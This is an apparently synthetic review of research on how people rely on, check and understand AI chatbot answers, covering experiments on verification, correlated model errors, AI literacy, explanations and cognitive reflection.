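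The unbalanced version made it harder for participants to match their reliance to the AI's performance, whereas reliance improved over time with the balanced version. The AI's bias and the participants' neglect of base rates also reinforced each other. This is worrying for people who use one system repeatedly, since they may absorb its errors into their own first answers. But the study was small and used invented patients, and the researchers added the analysis of change over time after registering their plans, so that analysis needs repeating.

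Base rates also affect what experiments can show about everyday use. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate on hotel reviews, but they chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, so participants lost little by resisting it. If people behaved the same way with the AI at its normal accuracy, and its errors were unrelated to theirs, they would get about 65% right, compared with 86% if they accepted all its advice. Some would probably notice that the AI was usually right and switch to its answer more often, which is another reason not to assume that RAIR and RSR stay the same across settings.

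### Limits of two-step experiments

Calculating RAIR and RSR requires people to answer once before they see the AI's advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with two or more steps. Asking for a first answer changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues note that people who have already worked on a problem are better prepared to judge advice, which may reduce over-reliance. People may also become attached to their first answer, which could explain the low RAIR in the hotel experiment.

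Guo and colleagues found some evidence of such an effect in a study of predictions about whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the ideal reliance level than those who saw the AI's prediction straight away, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Two-step experiments may therefore overstate how well calibrated people's reliance is when they see a chatbot's answer first.

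Another limitation is that the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, and many of the tasks had little to do with their expertise. Without help, people do only slightly better than chance on the hotel reviews. A low RSR in such a study may reflect a lack of knowledge about the subject more than a lack of critical thinking. In *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023) ran an image classification experiment with 100 people and found that participants who learned more about the task became better at knowing when to rely on themselves. A radiologist reading scans may likewise use advice very differently from a crowd worker sorting reviews.

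Most of the experiments also involve a choice between fixed options with one right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI often produces output with no single correct version, and that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for it. If a tenant asks a chatbot about an eviction notice, the reply might contain a dozen claims, two of them wrong, and a draft letter to her landlord. She might act on three of the claims, ignore the rest and rewrite the letter. Researchers could score each claim separately, but she probably had no opinion on most of them before she asked, and RAIR and RSR can't be calculated without a first answer.

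## Verification: checking what an AI says

The tenant with the eviction notice can verify the chatbot's reply even if she had no opinion before she asked. She can open the links in it, look up the notice period on a government website, ring a housing adviser, or paste the reply into a second chatbot. If she had asked for a program instead of a letter, she could run it. Each check finds some errors and misses others.

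### What different checks find

Opening the cited source is a quick way to expose an invented reference, but many answers give the reader nothing to open. Using word matching, Biswas and Lin flagged 31.9% of the chatbot answers they analysed as appealing to research, reports, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address. About a third of those flags were wrong, and the logs may omit links that users saw on screen. Correcting for the wrong flags alone still leaves about 16 answers that appeal to authority for every one that contains a web address.

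A real source may also fail to support the claim. One false statement in Lau and colleagues' fact-checking task was about a Nobel Prize-winning physicist called Dr Karen Schreiber, who does not exist. One version included a working link to a page about a different Dr Karen Schreiber on a Danish website about arthritis. Someone who checked only that the page existed and the name matched would have accepted the false statement.

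People who search for themselves don't depend on the chatbot's choice of sources, but its answer can still influence how they read what they find. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet over-reliance persisted. Participants who visited more non-AI web pages were not more accurate. The paper attributes this partly to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. When other sources contradicted the chatbot, some participants became unsure and sided with the chatbot. Others asked the chatbot to check its own answer, as the lawyer in the Avianca case did.

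An expert can notice what an answer leaves out. Running AI-written code is the most direct way to check it, but this tests only the cases the programmer tries. For example, a function that calculates ages correctly for 50 test dates may still fail for someone born on 29 February.

### Asking another AI

It is easy to check a chatbot's answer with a second chatbot, but the second often makes the same mistakes as the first. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

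AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at .77 on average. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only .1 to .3. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models from the same developer share more errors, and so do more accurate models. As models improve, asking a second one may therefore provide a less independent check.

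Suppose two chatbots each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about ten questions and would give the same wrong answer on only a few of those. A user who accepted only the answers they agreed on would hardly ever be misled. But if both are wrong on the same 60 questions and give the same wrong answer to 52 of them, they agree on 912 questions, and 52 of those shared answers (5.7%) are wrong. Accepting only shared answers then reduces the error rate from 10% to 5.7%, which is helpful but far from safe.

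Disagreement between chatbots is more informative than agreement. In the same example, they disagree on 88 questions and the first chatbot is wrong on 48 of them, so disagreement is a good reason to check other sources. A chatbot that opens a citation and compares it with the claim may do better than the chatbots in this example, because it uses outside evidence.

### The fact-checking task

The best evidence on whether people who report checking AI answers also judge them better comes from an experiment by Lau and colleagues. They recruited 200 adults online and analysed data from 191. Participants filled in the 13-item questionnaire, then pressed a button to make a chatbot built on GPT-4o present 12 statements that the researchers had prepared, six true and six false. One false statement was that George Mallory reached the summit of Everest in 1922.

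Three of the true statements and three of the false ones came with a working link to a relevant page. The other three in each set had a working link to an irrelevant page, a broken link, or no link. The researchers randomized which statement got which link for each participant. Participants marked each statement as correct, incorrect or unsure. The researchers told them that they could open the links and did not need search engines or other AI tools.

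For each extra point people scored on the questionnaire's five-point scale, their accuracy in judging the statements was 6.9 percentage points higher on average, or less than one more correct answer out of 12. Questionnaire scores explained 6% of the variance in accuracy. The table gives the same figures for each facet, with the variance explained in brackets. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

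| One point higher on | All 12 statements | Useful source given | No useful source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 6.9 (6%) | 3.5 (1%)* | 10.3 (8%) |
| Verification | 6.6 (8%) | 4.7 (3%) | 8.4 (8%) |
| Motivation | 3.8 (3%) | 0.9 (0%)* | 6.6 (6%) |
| Reflection | 2.8 (2%)* | 1.4 (0%)* | 4.2 (2%) |

Accuracy was most clearly linked to the total score when the chatbot gave no useful source. Based on the published standard errors, the gap between 10.3 and 3.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about .02). When there was a useful source, verification was the only facet that predicted accuracy, as one would expect if it measures a habit of opening sources. Motivation also predicted accuracy overall, but Lau and colleagues tested each facet separately. People who want to understand AI tend to report more checking, so the motivation result may partly reflect verification.

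Lau and colleagues conclude that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere when the chatbot didn't provide any. That is possible, but they did not record clicks or searches, or measure topic knowledge, so participants may have already known that Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web. Knowledge could even lower a score. The answer key treats the Stockton and Darlington Railway, opened in 1825, as the first public railway, but a railway historian might mark that false because the horse-drawn Surrey Iron Railway opened in 1803.

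The evidence that high scorers checked more is weak. After the task, participants rated how many statements they had verified, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Each additional point on the questionnaire was associated with a rating only 0.28 higher, and questionnaire scores explained 2% of the variance in ratings. For the verification facet, the figures were slightly higher, at 0.32 and 4%. Both measures are self-reports, and filling in a questionnaire about checking just before the task may have reminded some people to check. Lau and colleagues don't report whether the people who said they checked more were more accurate.

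Another problem is that the scoring counts "unsure" as a wrong answer. If two participants each know only six of the twelve answers, one who marks the rest "unsure" scores 50%, while one who guesses scores 75% on average. Accuracy in this task therefore partly measures willingness to guess. Suspicion alone would not raise the score, because half the statements were true.

For statements with a useful source, each extra point on the total score went with 3.5 percentage points more right answers and 3.5 points fewer "unsure" ones. Because right, wrong and unsure answers add up to 100%, the share of wrong verdicts was practically the same for high and low scorers. High scorers gave more verdicts and did better than guessing, but they were not misled less often. A higher verification score, by contrast, went with about 2.3 percentage points fewer wrong verdicts. Most of these estimates are uncertain,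 and Lau and colleagues do not give the share of "unsure" answers for statements without a useful source, where the link with accuracy was strongest.

In *Machine Learning for Predictive Evaluation of Students' Interactions with AI-Generated Content*, Dziubanovska and Maslii surveyed 210 economics students in Ukraine. They found a much stronger correlation, .586, between how often students said they checked AI information and their scores on an adapted Watson–Glaser test. That test measures general reasoning, such as judging the strength of arguments, so the result doesn't show that students who checked more were better at judging AI answers.

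Dziubanovska and Maslii also argue that doubt without checking is not a sign of critical thinking. Doubt correlated positively with the test score (.276), but it was associated with lower odds of a high score once their model controlled for checking and consulting others. Their conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow from their data, because their measure of doubt also covered whether students looked for further arguments to confirm or disprove the answer.

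### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, and the previous section showed that scrutinizing a good AI can make results worse. A check pays on average if:

error rate × cost of an error × chance of catching it > cost of the check

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot for a tax deadline. The answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a missed deadline would cost $200. Checking the tax authority's website would catch 80% of such mistakes and take $5 worth of her time. The check would save an expected 0.05 × $200 × 0.8 = $8, so it is worth doing. If the chatbot were wrong only 1% of the time, the check would save an expected $1.60 and would not be worth doing. The break-even error rate is $5 / ($200 × 0.8), or about 3.1%.

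Checks can also lead people to reject right answers. If the bookkeeper misread the website and rejected 2% of the chatbot's right answers, at a cost of $50 each time, the value of the check would fall by 0.95 × 0.02 × $50 = $0.95. This is another reason not to check everything, especially when the person checking knows little about the subject.

The formula is easy to apply only if the user knows the error rate, which varies widely between kinds of question. Users can often judge how serious an error would be better than how likely it is, so when the likelihood is unclear, it makes sense to decide whether to check an answer by how serious an error would be.

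People can also choose how long to keep checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who looks for errors in an AI's drafts and stops when another minute of checking is no longer worth the time. That point depends on the stakes, the value of the worker's time and how easy the errors are to find, but not on how often the AI errs. Suppose checking is worthwhile until only 3% of drafts still contain an error. The worker will stop at 3% whether the AI makes errors in 12% of its drafts or 6%, but will get there sooner with the more accurate AI. Making checking easier, by contrast, does reduce the number of errors that get through.

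This result assumes that the worker knows the error rate. If every minute of checking finds the same fraction of the remaining errors, a worker who thinks errors are half as common as they are will stop too soon and let through twice as many as a worker who knows the true rate. Overconfidence in an AI can therefore do harm even when people check its work.

Users of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also have to decide when to check. If each of ten steps has a 2% chance of going wrong, there is an 18% chance of at least one error. Checking after every step interrupts the user ten times, but checking only at the end may mean redoing every step after the mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models the decision as a trade-off between the effort of confirming steps and the effort of recovering from errors.

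Checking may also become more tiring with repetition. Lau and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that constant source-checking, error monitoring and prompt refinement can contribute to "AI fatigue", which may lead people to use AI less. They suggest that fatigue might also make people less likely to keep checking, but this is a hypothesis for future studies to test. If they are right, people who try to check every answer may become less likely to check the important ones.

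### Whether easier checks reduce over-reliance

People seem to respond to how much effort checking takes and what they gain from it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes five experiments in which 731 people tried to identify which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could find the error by following it, without solving the maze themselves.

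The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Small mazes are easy to solve without help, so the explanation saved participants little effort. In large mazes, following the path was far easier than finding the exit. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected an effect in medium mazes too, so their account did not predict exactly how hard a task has to be before explanations help.

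The researchers then varied the explanation and the reward. Participants who got written directions ("left, up, right") relied on wrong suggestions more than those who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as those who got no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. In another experiment, participants over-relied less when a right answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

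These results are evidence against the view that people inevitably over-rely on AI. They also suggest that circumstances can matter more than disposition. The researchers had expected explanations to make less difference to people who enjoy hard thinking. They did not find this pattern in the large mazes, but they did find it in the medium mazes in a later exploratory analysis.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations, however, because readers can see from the explanation alone that the AI is wrong if its path goes through a wall. A chatbot's reasons for a legal claim can be clear and consistent even if the statute it cites does not exist. Making those reasons easier to read would not make the claim easier to check, and might make it more persuasive.

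Research on language models supports this distinction. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge AI answers about a document. When people also had an explanation written by a language model, they trusted and relied on the answers more than when they had only the document, and the explanation led them to miss errors. A set of top-ranked extracts made them rely on the answers less than the document alone did. Neither aid made people more accurate at judging answers that combined information into lists or summaries. Extracts may help less with these answers because the reader has to judge whether the whole answer is complete and fair.

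*Is That Clear?* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment by Kim and colleagues. Explanations could increase people's reliance on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. Both explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make errors easier to find. Explanations might also help by teaching people enough about a subject to judge later answers better, but a single session with mazes could not show this.

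### How often people check

People report checking much more often than researchers observe them doing so. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), a study of citations that cannot be traced, 86.7% of respondents said they verify references, but 41.5% admitted to risky practices. The paper treats this as a sign that respondents overstated how much they check. Most of the 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria surveyed for *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) also said they verify AI outputs.

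Direct observation gives lower figures. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students rarely used the references. They used ChatGPT's most, but clicked on only about 12% of them and hovered over about 22%. They still rated their satisfaction with most systems above 4 out of 5 on average. The study was small, and some questions were general, such as why leaves change colour, so the students may have felt able to judge those answers without help.

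Someone who checks one AI answer in ten can honestly say that she verifies AI outputs, so the surveys and the click counts are consistent. A survey question about whether people checked the last answer they acted on would be easier to compare with logs.

Much of the checking that does happen takes place inside the chat. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, analysed 10,536 ChatGPT messages from 36 US undergraduates over a year. They describe how students diagnose bad answers and recover by rephrasing, adding context or starting again, a skill they call "repair literacy". This helps when an answer is visibly bad, but a student has no reason to repair a wrong answer that looks fine.

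People's checking habits mostly fit the cost formula. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, participants said they verified answers for university essays or work but often didn't check simple facts or matters of little personal importance. Many also waited to check until an answer seemed strange, which saves effort but misses errors that look plausible.

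Experience of errors is also associated with checking. Oyemike and colleagues found that 91.5% of users who had trouble with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of other users. They also point out that checking is harder where mobile data is expensive and connections are poor. The cost formula predicts that people with these problems would check less, but in the survey the problems had little or no relation to reported checking. Some users may have had no cheaper way to get a reliable answer.

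The design of an answer can encourage or discourage checking. When a chatbot suggested verifying its answer, users in Biswas and Lin's logs were somewhat more likely to ask it to support the answer or to object, though the suggestion may not have been the cause. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) logged clicks on links and found that one way of displaying the model's uncertainty made people less likely to open sources. One participant explained that the tool had already summarized the key information.

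Requiring a person to approve each stage doesn't guarantee a real check either. For *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a system for writing literature reviews that requires human approval at set points. After a short trial, 22 of 63 participants (34.9%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. This was a stated intention, and people writing real reviews might be more careful with work published under their own names.

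### Answers beyond the user's competence

People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have produced, such as a path through a maze, but many answers are as hard to check as to produce. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that firms gain most from AI where checking an output takes much less work than producing it. A date copied from a contract into a form is easy to check against the original. Checking a judgment about whether the contract is a good one takes nearly as much work as making that judgment, so the AI saves little work if someone reviews its answer properly.

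Checking an AI's answers is harder for users without the relevant expertise. Most participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* who did not verify answers seemed to lack the knowledge to do so. People usually check an answer when it seems strange, but users without this knowledge are the least likely to notice that cue, even though they need it most.

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. The answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would do harm that she values at $10,000, so the expected loss from accepting it unchecked is $500. If she reads the leaflets but understands only enough to catch 10% of errors, her check reduces the expected loss by $50, to $450. Asking a pharmacist who catches 90% of errors would reduce it from $500 to $50. Reading the leaflets is worthwhile if it takes only a few minutes, but it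 could do harm if it reassured her enough that she didn't ask the pharmacist.

A lay reader can check whether a cited case exists, whether a column of figures adds up, or whether a quotation appears in the source. But these checks can't show whether a legal argument overlooks the most important precedent. When they could miss a serious error of that kind and no expert is available, the safest option is not to act on the answer.

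## Understanding how AI systems work

Nobody can check every AI answer, so it would help to know which ones are likely to be wrong. Lau and colleagues expect people to gain this knowledge by learning how AI systems work, and call such understanding foundational to critical thinking in AI use. Much of the research doesn't test this idea, because it measures people's interest in AI or their confidence about it rather than what they know.

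### Wanting to understand, believing one understands, and understanding

Suppose three people use the same chatbot for legal research. Amir wants to understand language models but hasn't learned much about them. Beth is sure she understands them but wrongly believes that a chatbot looks up every answer in a database. Carla has no interest in the subject, but a colleague once told her that chatbots often make up details of little-known cases. Only Carla knows something that would help her decide which citations to check.

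Amir would score highest on Lau and colleagues' motivation facet, Beth on a typical self-rating of AI literacy, and Carla on a well-designed test. Self-ratings are the most common choice in studies that also examine how people use AI. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) used one with people writing short essays, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used one with people choosing between AI advisers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) gave school students a questionnaire before they worked on science problems with a chatbot.

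| Instrument | What people do | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues' motivation facet | Rate how much they try to find out how AI produces answers | Wanting to understand |
| Hossain's core AI literacy items | Rate their ability to, for example, detect errors and bias in AI content | Believing one understands |
| Gao and colleagues' survey | Rate their awareness of AI and its limits, and how often they use it | Believing one understands, plus use |
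| Park and colleagues' survey | Rate their skill with AI, familiarity with its limits and frequency of use | Believing one understands, plus use |
| Clerc and colleagues' questionnaire | Say, for example, whether they know ChatGPT's limits and find it reliable | Believing one understands, plus attitudes |
| GLAT, by Jin and colleagues | Answer multiple-choice questions | Understanding, plus knowing how to use AI |

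Verí found almost no correlation between self-rated and tested AI literacy, so self-ratings are a poor substitute for testing it. Even a good test score doesn't always mean that someone understands how AI works, because tests such as GLAT also cover how to use it.

### The argument that understanding improves reliance

The argument has three steps:

1. Understanding how AI works tells people where it is likely to fail.
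2. They notice when a question is of that kind.
3. They then do something different, such as checking the answer or asking an expert.

A lesson about AI can lose some of its effect at each step. If 80% of users learn where a chatbot tends to fail, half of those recognize a risky question when they ask one, and half of those check the answer, the lesson will lead only 20% of users to check.

Some knowledge about models helps people predict errors, such as knowing that models make up details more often about rare topics. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 legal questions and gets 30 of the 100 about obscure cases wrong and 18 of the other 900. A lawyer who has time to check 100 answers can find up to 30 of the 48 errors by choosing the obscure cases, compared with about five if she chooses at random. She still has to check each answer to find out whether it is wrong, because 70 of the 100 about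 obscure cases are right and she would lose those if she rejected them all.

Knowing the basic mechanism is much less informative on its own. A model produces right and wrong answers by predicting words in the same way, so someone who knows only this has no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Knowing that errors are concentrated in rare topics does help the lawyer, and Carla learned that without learning anything about how models work. The best reason to teach the mechanism as well is that it may help people anticipate errors they haven't been warned about. Someone who knows why chatbots make up obscure cases might also suspect their answers about obscure drug interactions.

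An overall accuracy figure has the same weakness, because it applies equally to every answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) questions what a score of 85% on MMLU, a widely used benchmark, means to an everyday user. It proposes simple summaries of how a model is likely to perform, along with teaching about AI's abilities and limits. It also notes that users often don't know that a model's explanations can be inconsistent or misrepresent how it reached an answer. Correcting this misconception would probably be more useful than a lesson on word prediction, because users see such explanations all the time and may take them as evidence.

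Recognizing a question that a chatbot is likely to get wrong takes knowledge of the subject. An experienced lawyer can tell that a case is obscure, but a tenant asking about an eviction notice probably can't, because all the cases are equally unfamiliar to her. She may know that chatbots are less reliable on rare topics without knowing that her question is about one. Understanding AI is therefore likely to help experts in a subject more than beginners.

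People who recognize a risk may still not act on it, because checking takes time and they may expect no consequences from skipping it. People can also start checking without understanding why AI makes mistakes. All 14 students Hossain interviewed had come across made-up citations, and students in his study had mostly learned to verify answers by experimenting on their own, not from formal teaching. Bad experiences may change behaviour more than explanations do, though interviews can't show this.

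Knowledge of AI also goes out of date, and the most useful knowledge seems to date fastest. Language models still generate text by predicting words, but knowing this gives people little idea of where the models fail. Warnings about particular weaknesses are more useful, but developers may fix those weaknesses. For example, the best models now do far better on Artificial Analysis's hard factual questions than they did in November 2025, so someone who still relied on the old results would reject too many right answers.

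### AI literacy and overconfidence

To decide when to rely on AI, people need some idea of how well they are doing with its help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, found that people with higher AI literacy were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately. In their first study, 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and assessed their own performance. They did better than people working alone but overestimated their results by a wide margin, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*. A second study, with 452 people, replicated the findings.

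On this kind of task, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, which is known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found that this effect disappeared when people used AI, because strong and weak performers were about equally overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review, argues that AI weakens the link between people's performance and their self-assessment instead of simply exaggerating the usual pattern. This may be because getting an answer easily from ChatGPT gives people little sense of how hard the problem was.

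The link between AI literacy and overconfidence is a correlation, so it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. When people rate their own literacy, those who judge themselves generously may overrate both their knowledge of AI and their test results. People who know that AI is good at reasoning may also expect too much of it on these problems. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. Testing technical knowledge separately from self-ratings would help distinguish these explanations.

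Fernandes and colleagues' finding concerns self-assessment, rather than the amount or appropriateness of reliance. Suppose two people accept the same ChatGPT answers to the 20 problems and each get 14 right. One estimates her score correctly, while the other thinks he got 18. Their reliance was equally appropriate, but his overconfidence might lead him to rely on ChatGPT too much next time, because he thinks there is less to gain from checking.

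AI users aren't always overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted how many of six questions they would get right on a final test. Those who had used an AI assistant without added support underestimated their scores by an average of 0.53 questions, and those who had not used AI did so by 0.93. The differences between conditions could be due to chance. But *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* reports that people making diagnostic decisions matched their confidence to their accuracy best when unaided. How AI affects self-assessment therefore seems to depend on the task and on what people are asked to predict.

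### AI literacy and the amount of reliance

Gao and colleagues had 149 people in India and the US each write two short texts, on topics such as a favourite food or a request for leave from work, while GPT-4o suggested how to continue. They measured reliance directly, as the share of each finished text that came from the AI. Among the 109 participants who had seen a chart of the AI's supposed values, each extra point of self-rated awareness of AI's limits, on a seven-point scale, was associated with an AI share about five percentage points lower.

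This association is weak evidence even about the amount of reliance. It comes from an exploratory analysis, and participants rated their awareness after writing. The analysis also didn't adjust for country, although the AI wrote 44% of Indian participants' texts on average and 18% of Americans'. People who rated themselves as more aware of AI's limits didn't accept a smaller share of suggestions, so they may have written more text of their own or deleted more of the AI's.

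Relying less on AI doesn't necessarily mean relying on it better. Gao and colleagues couldn't divide the suggestions into right and wrong ones because there is no correct favourite food. A participant who ignored every suggestion would have had the lowest possible reliance score, even if many of the suggestions would have improved the text.

The main experiment provides stronger evidence that information about an AI system can change how much people use it. Gao and colleagues showed one randomly chosen group a chart of the AI's values before they wrote. The chart was based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions on topics such as trust and religion. The AI wrote 24% of this group's text, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart. But most of the AI's suggestions were neutral towards the values in the chart, so the chart can't have helped people much in picking out biased ones. It may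 instead have made them more reluctant to use any AI text.

Hossain's survey of 382 undergraduates asked how they rely on AI in their writing, and he sorted them into four types by their highest score:

- **Strategic** users (34.3%) use AI deliberately and check what it produces.
- **Instrumental** users (30.9%) give it limited tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence.
- **Dialogic** users (30.4%) develop text with it over several exchanges.
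- **Dependent** users (4.5%) hand over much of the writing and revise little.

Students who rated their AI literacy higher had lower odds of being Dependent rather than Strategic. Hossain reports an odds ratio of 0.11, so each extra point of overall literacy divided these odds by about nine. This overstates the role of knowledge because the overall score appears to be the average of core literacy and previous experience with AI. His model also holds experience constant, so raising the average by one point requires two extra points of core literacy. Each point of core literacy therefore multiplied the odds by √0.11, or about 0.33. That is still a large difference, but the estimate is very uncertain because only 17 students were Dependent.

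The link between strategic use and AI literacy may be partly due to similar survey questions. Students count as strategic users if they agree with statements such as "I verify facts in AI-generated text against authoritative sources." In the literacy questions, students report whether they can detect errors and bias in AI content. Students who see themselves as careful are likely to score high on both, whether or not they find any errors.

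Hossain also found that students with higher literacy scores reported more reliance overall, but not after he accounted for their previous experience with AI. His measure of overall reliance averages all 20 questions about the four types, including those about checking facts, so a student who starts checking every AI claim would get a higher reliance score. The survey measures the kinds and amounts of reliance students reported, not whether they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

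Park and colleagues studied which AI advisers people prefer when there is no right answer. They gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. Each participant saw replies from three advisers, which the researchers had matched to the participant's values. One recommended the option that fit those values and gave reasons based on them. Another recommended the same option for different reasons, and the third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite option.

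Participants chose the third adviser 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. When they then considered new tasks, they declined to use any adviser in 12% of choices about asking for advice and 38% of choices about letting an adviser act for them. These choices measure preferences and willingness to rely on AI, but they can't measure appropriate reliance because the dilemmas had no correct option and the new tasks were hypothetical.

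For an exploratory analysis, Park and colleagues also grouped participants by their average self-rated AI literacy, with 38 people below 5 out of 7, 58 from 5 to just under 6, and 25 at 6 or above. The paper reports no result for these groups, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether AI literacy affects reliance. Even if the top group had turned down the advisers more often, this would have shown only that its members were less willing to use the advisers.

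### Teaching people how AI works

Clerc and colleagues tested whether a two-hour workshop changes how students aged 13 to 15 use a chatbot. The workshop taught students at a French school how language models generate text, why their answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why fluent answers still need scrutiny. The students also practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot, as did students who had not attended.

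Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which students could use or replace. Without telling them, the researchers had left important information out of half the prompts, which made the chatbot likely to give a poor answer.

| | Workshop (76 students) | No workshop (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted good prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
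| Ability to tell good prompts from incomplete ones (d′) | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group accepted fewer incomplete prompts and asked more follow-up questions. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on how good the prompt was. But the difference in d′ was not statistically significant (p = .15), so it isn't clear that they became better at recognizing incomplete prompts. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop instead helped students act on the problems they noticed.

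Students also need to know what to do when they doubt a prompt. Students who hadn't attended the workshop scored about four points lower on average when they replaced a good prompt than when they used it, probably because their replacements left out something important. Students who had attended didn't have this drop in scores.

This is closer to appropriate reliance than a measure of how much students used the chatbot, because it includes both good and bad cases. However, most of the measures concern prompts, and accepting a poor prompt is different from accepting a wrong answer. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than randomly assigning students, so the groups may have differed in science ability. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test.

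The results also can't show that understanding language models caused the difference. Clerc and colleagues didn't test what students had learned about the models, and the practice with prompts and answers might have had the same effect on its own. What students thought they knew didn't predict their results. Their scores on the questionnaire about ChatGPT, which included whether they knew its limits, had a correlation of .01 with their final scores.

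Clerc and colleagues also cite Puppart and Aru's experiment on over-reliance itself, in which a short AI literacy intervention did not reduce students' acceptance of incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. To isolate the effect of understanding, researchers could teach one group how models work, give another a list of common errors, and have a third practise checking answers. They would then need to test what each group learned and measure how often its members accepted right answers as well as wrong ones.

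## Reflection and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Knowing that chatbots make mistakes doesn't help people who accept a plausible answer before they have thought about it. Cognitive reflection is psychologists' term for holding back an intuitive answer to reason further. The reflection facet of Lau and colleagues' scale instead measures how much people think about AI's ethical and social effects. Someone could get full marks on this facet and still copy a wrong date from a chatbot, or score low and still stop to question a total that looks too neat.

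### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Shane Frederick published the usual measure of cognitive reflection, the Cognitive Reflection Test, in 2005. In one of its questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

Lau and colleagues gave 376 US adults a newer version with four questions. One asks how many sheep a farmer has left if he had 15 and all but 8 died, and 84% correctly answered 8. Another asks how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long, and only 35% correctly answered that there is none.

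The researchers expected people who scored higher on the AI scale, and especially on its reflection facet, to do better on these questions. Instead, each extra point on the scale was associated with 0.16 fewer right answers out of four, and scale scores explained 1% of the variance. The association was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 fewer right answers to 0.02 more, so any benefit is likely to be very small. Results for the reflection facet alone were similar.

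Lau and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the scale and the test. They argue that the test depends heavily on intelligence, numeracy and working memory, and that many online participants have seen its questions before. Other work supports both points for the original three questions. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, note that those questions require numeric ability as well as reflection. *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* (2016) addresses familiarity with the questions and recommends using newer ones.

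However, Lau and colleagues used newer questions. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016) developed this version of the test in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* to add new questions and reduce the role of numeracy. The question about the hole takes no arithmetic once the reader notices the trick, and 65% of participants got it wrong, so most of them can't have memorized the answer.

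A critic would conclude that people who say they think critically about AI are no more likely than others to question an answer that feels right. This matters because Lau and colleagues base their account on dual-process theory and expect critical thinkers to override their intuitive acceptance of AI outputs. In the scale's defence, the puzzles involve no AI and no sources to check, and the scale did predict accuracy in the fact-checking task. Both points may be true, since high scorers could have better checking habits without being quicker to doubt a plausible answer. Their greatest risk would then be errors that give them no reason to check.

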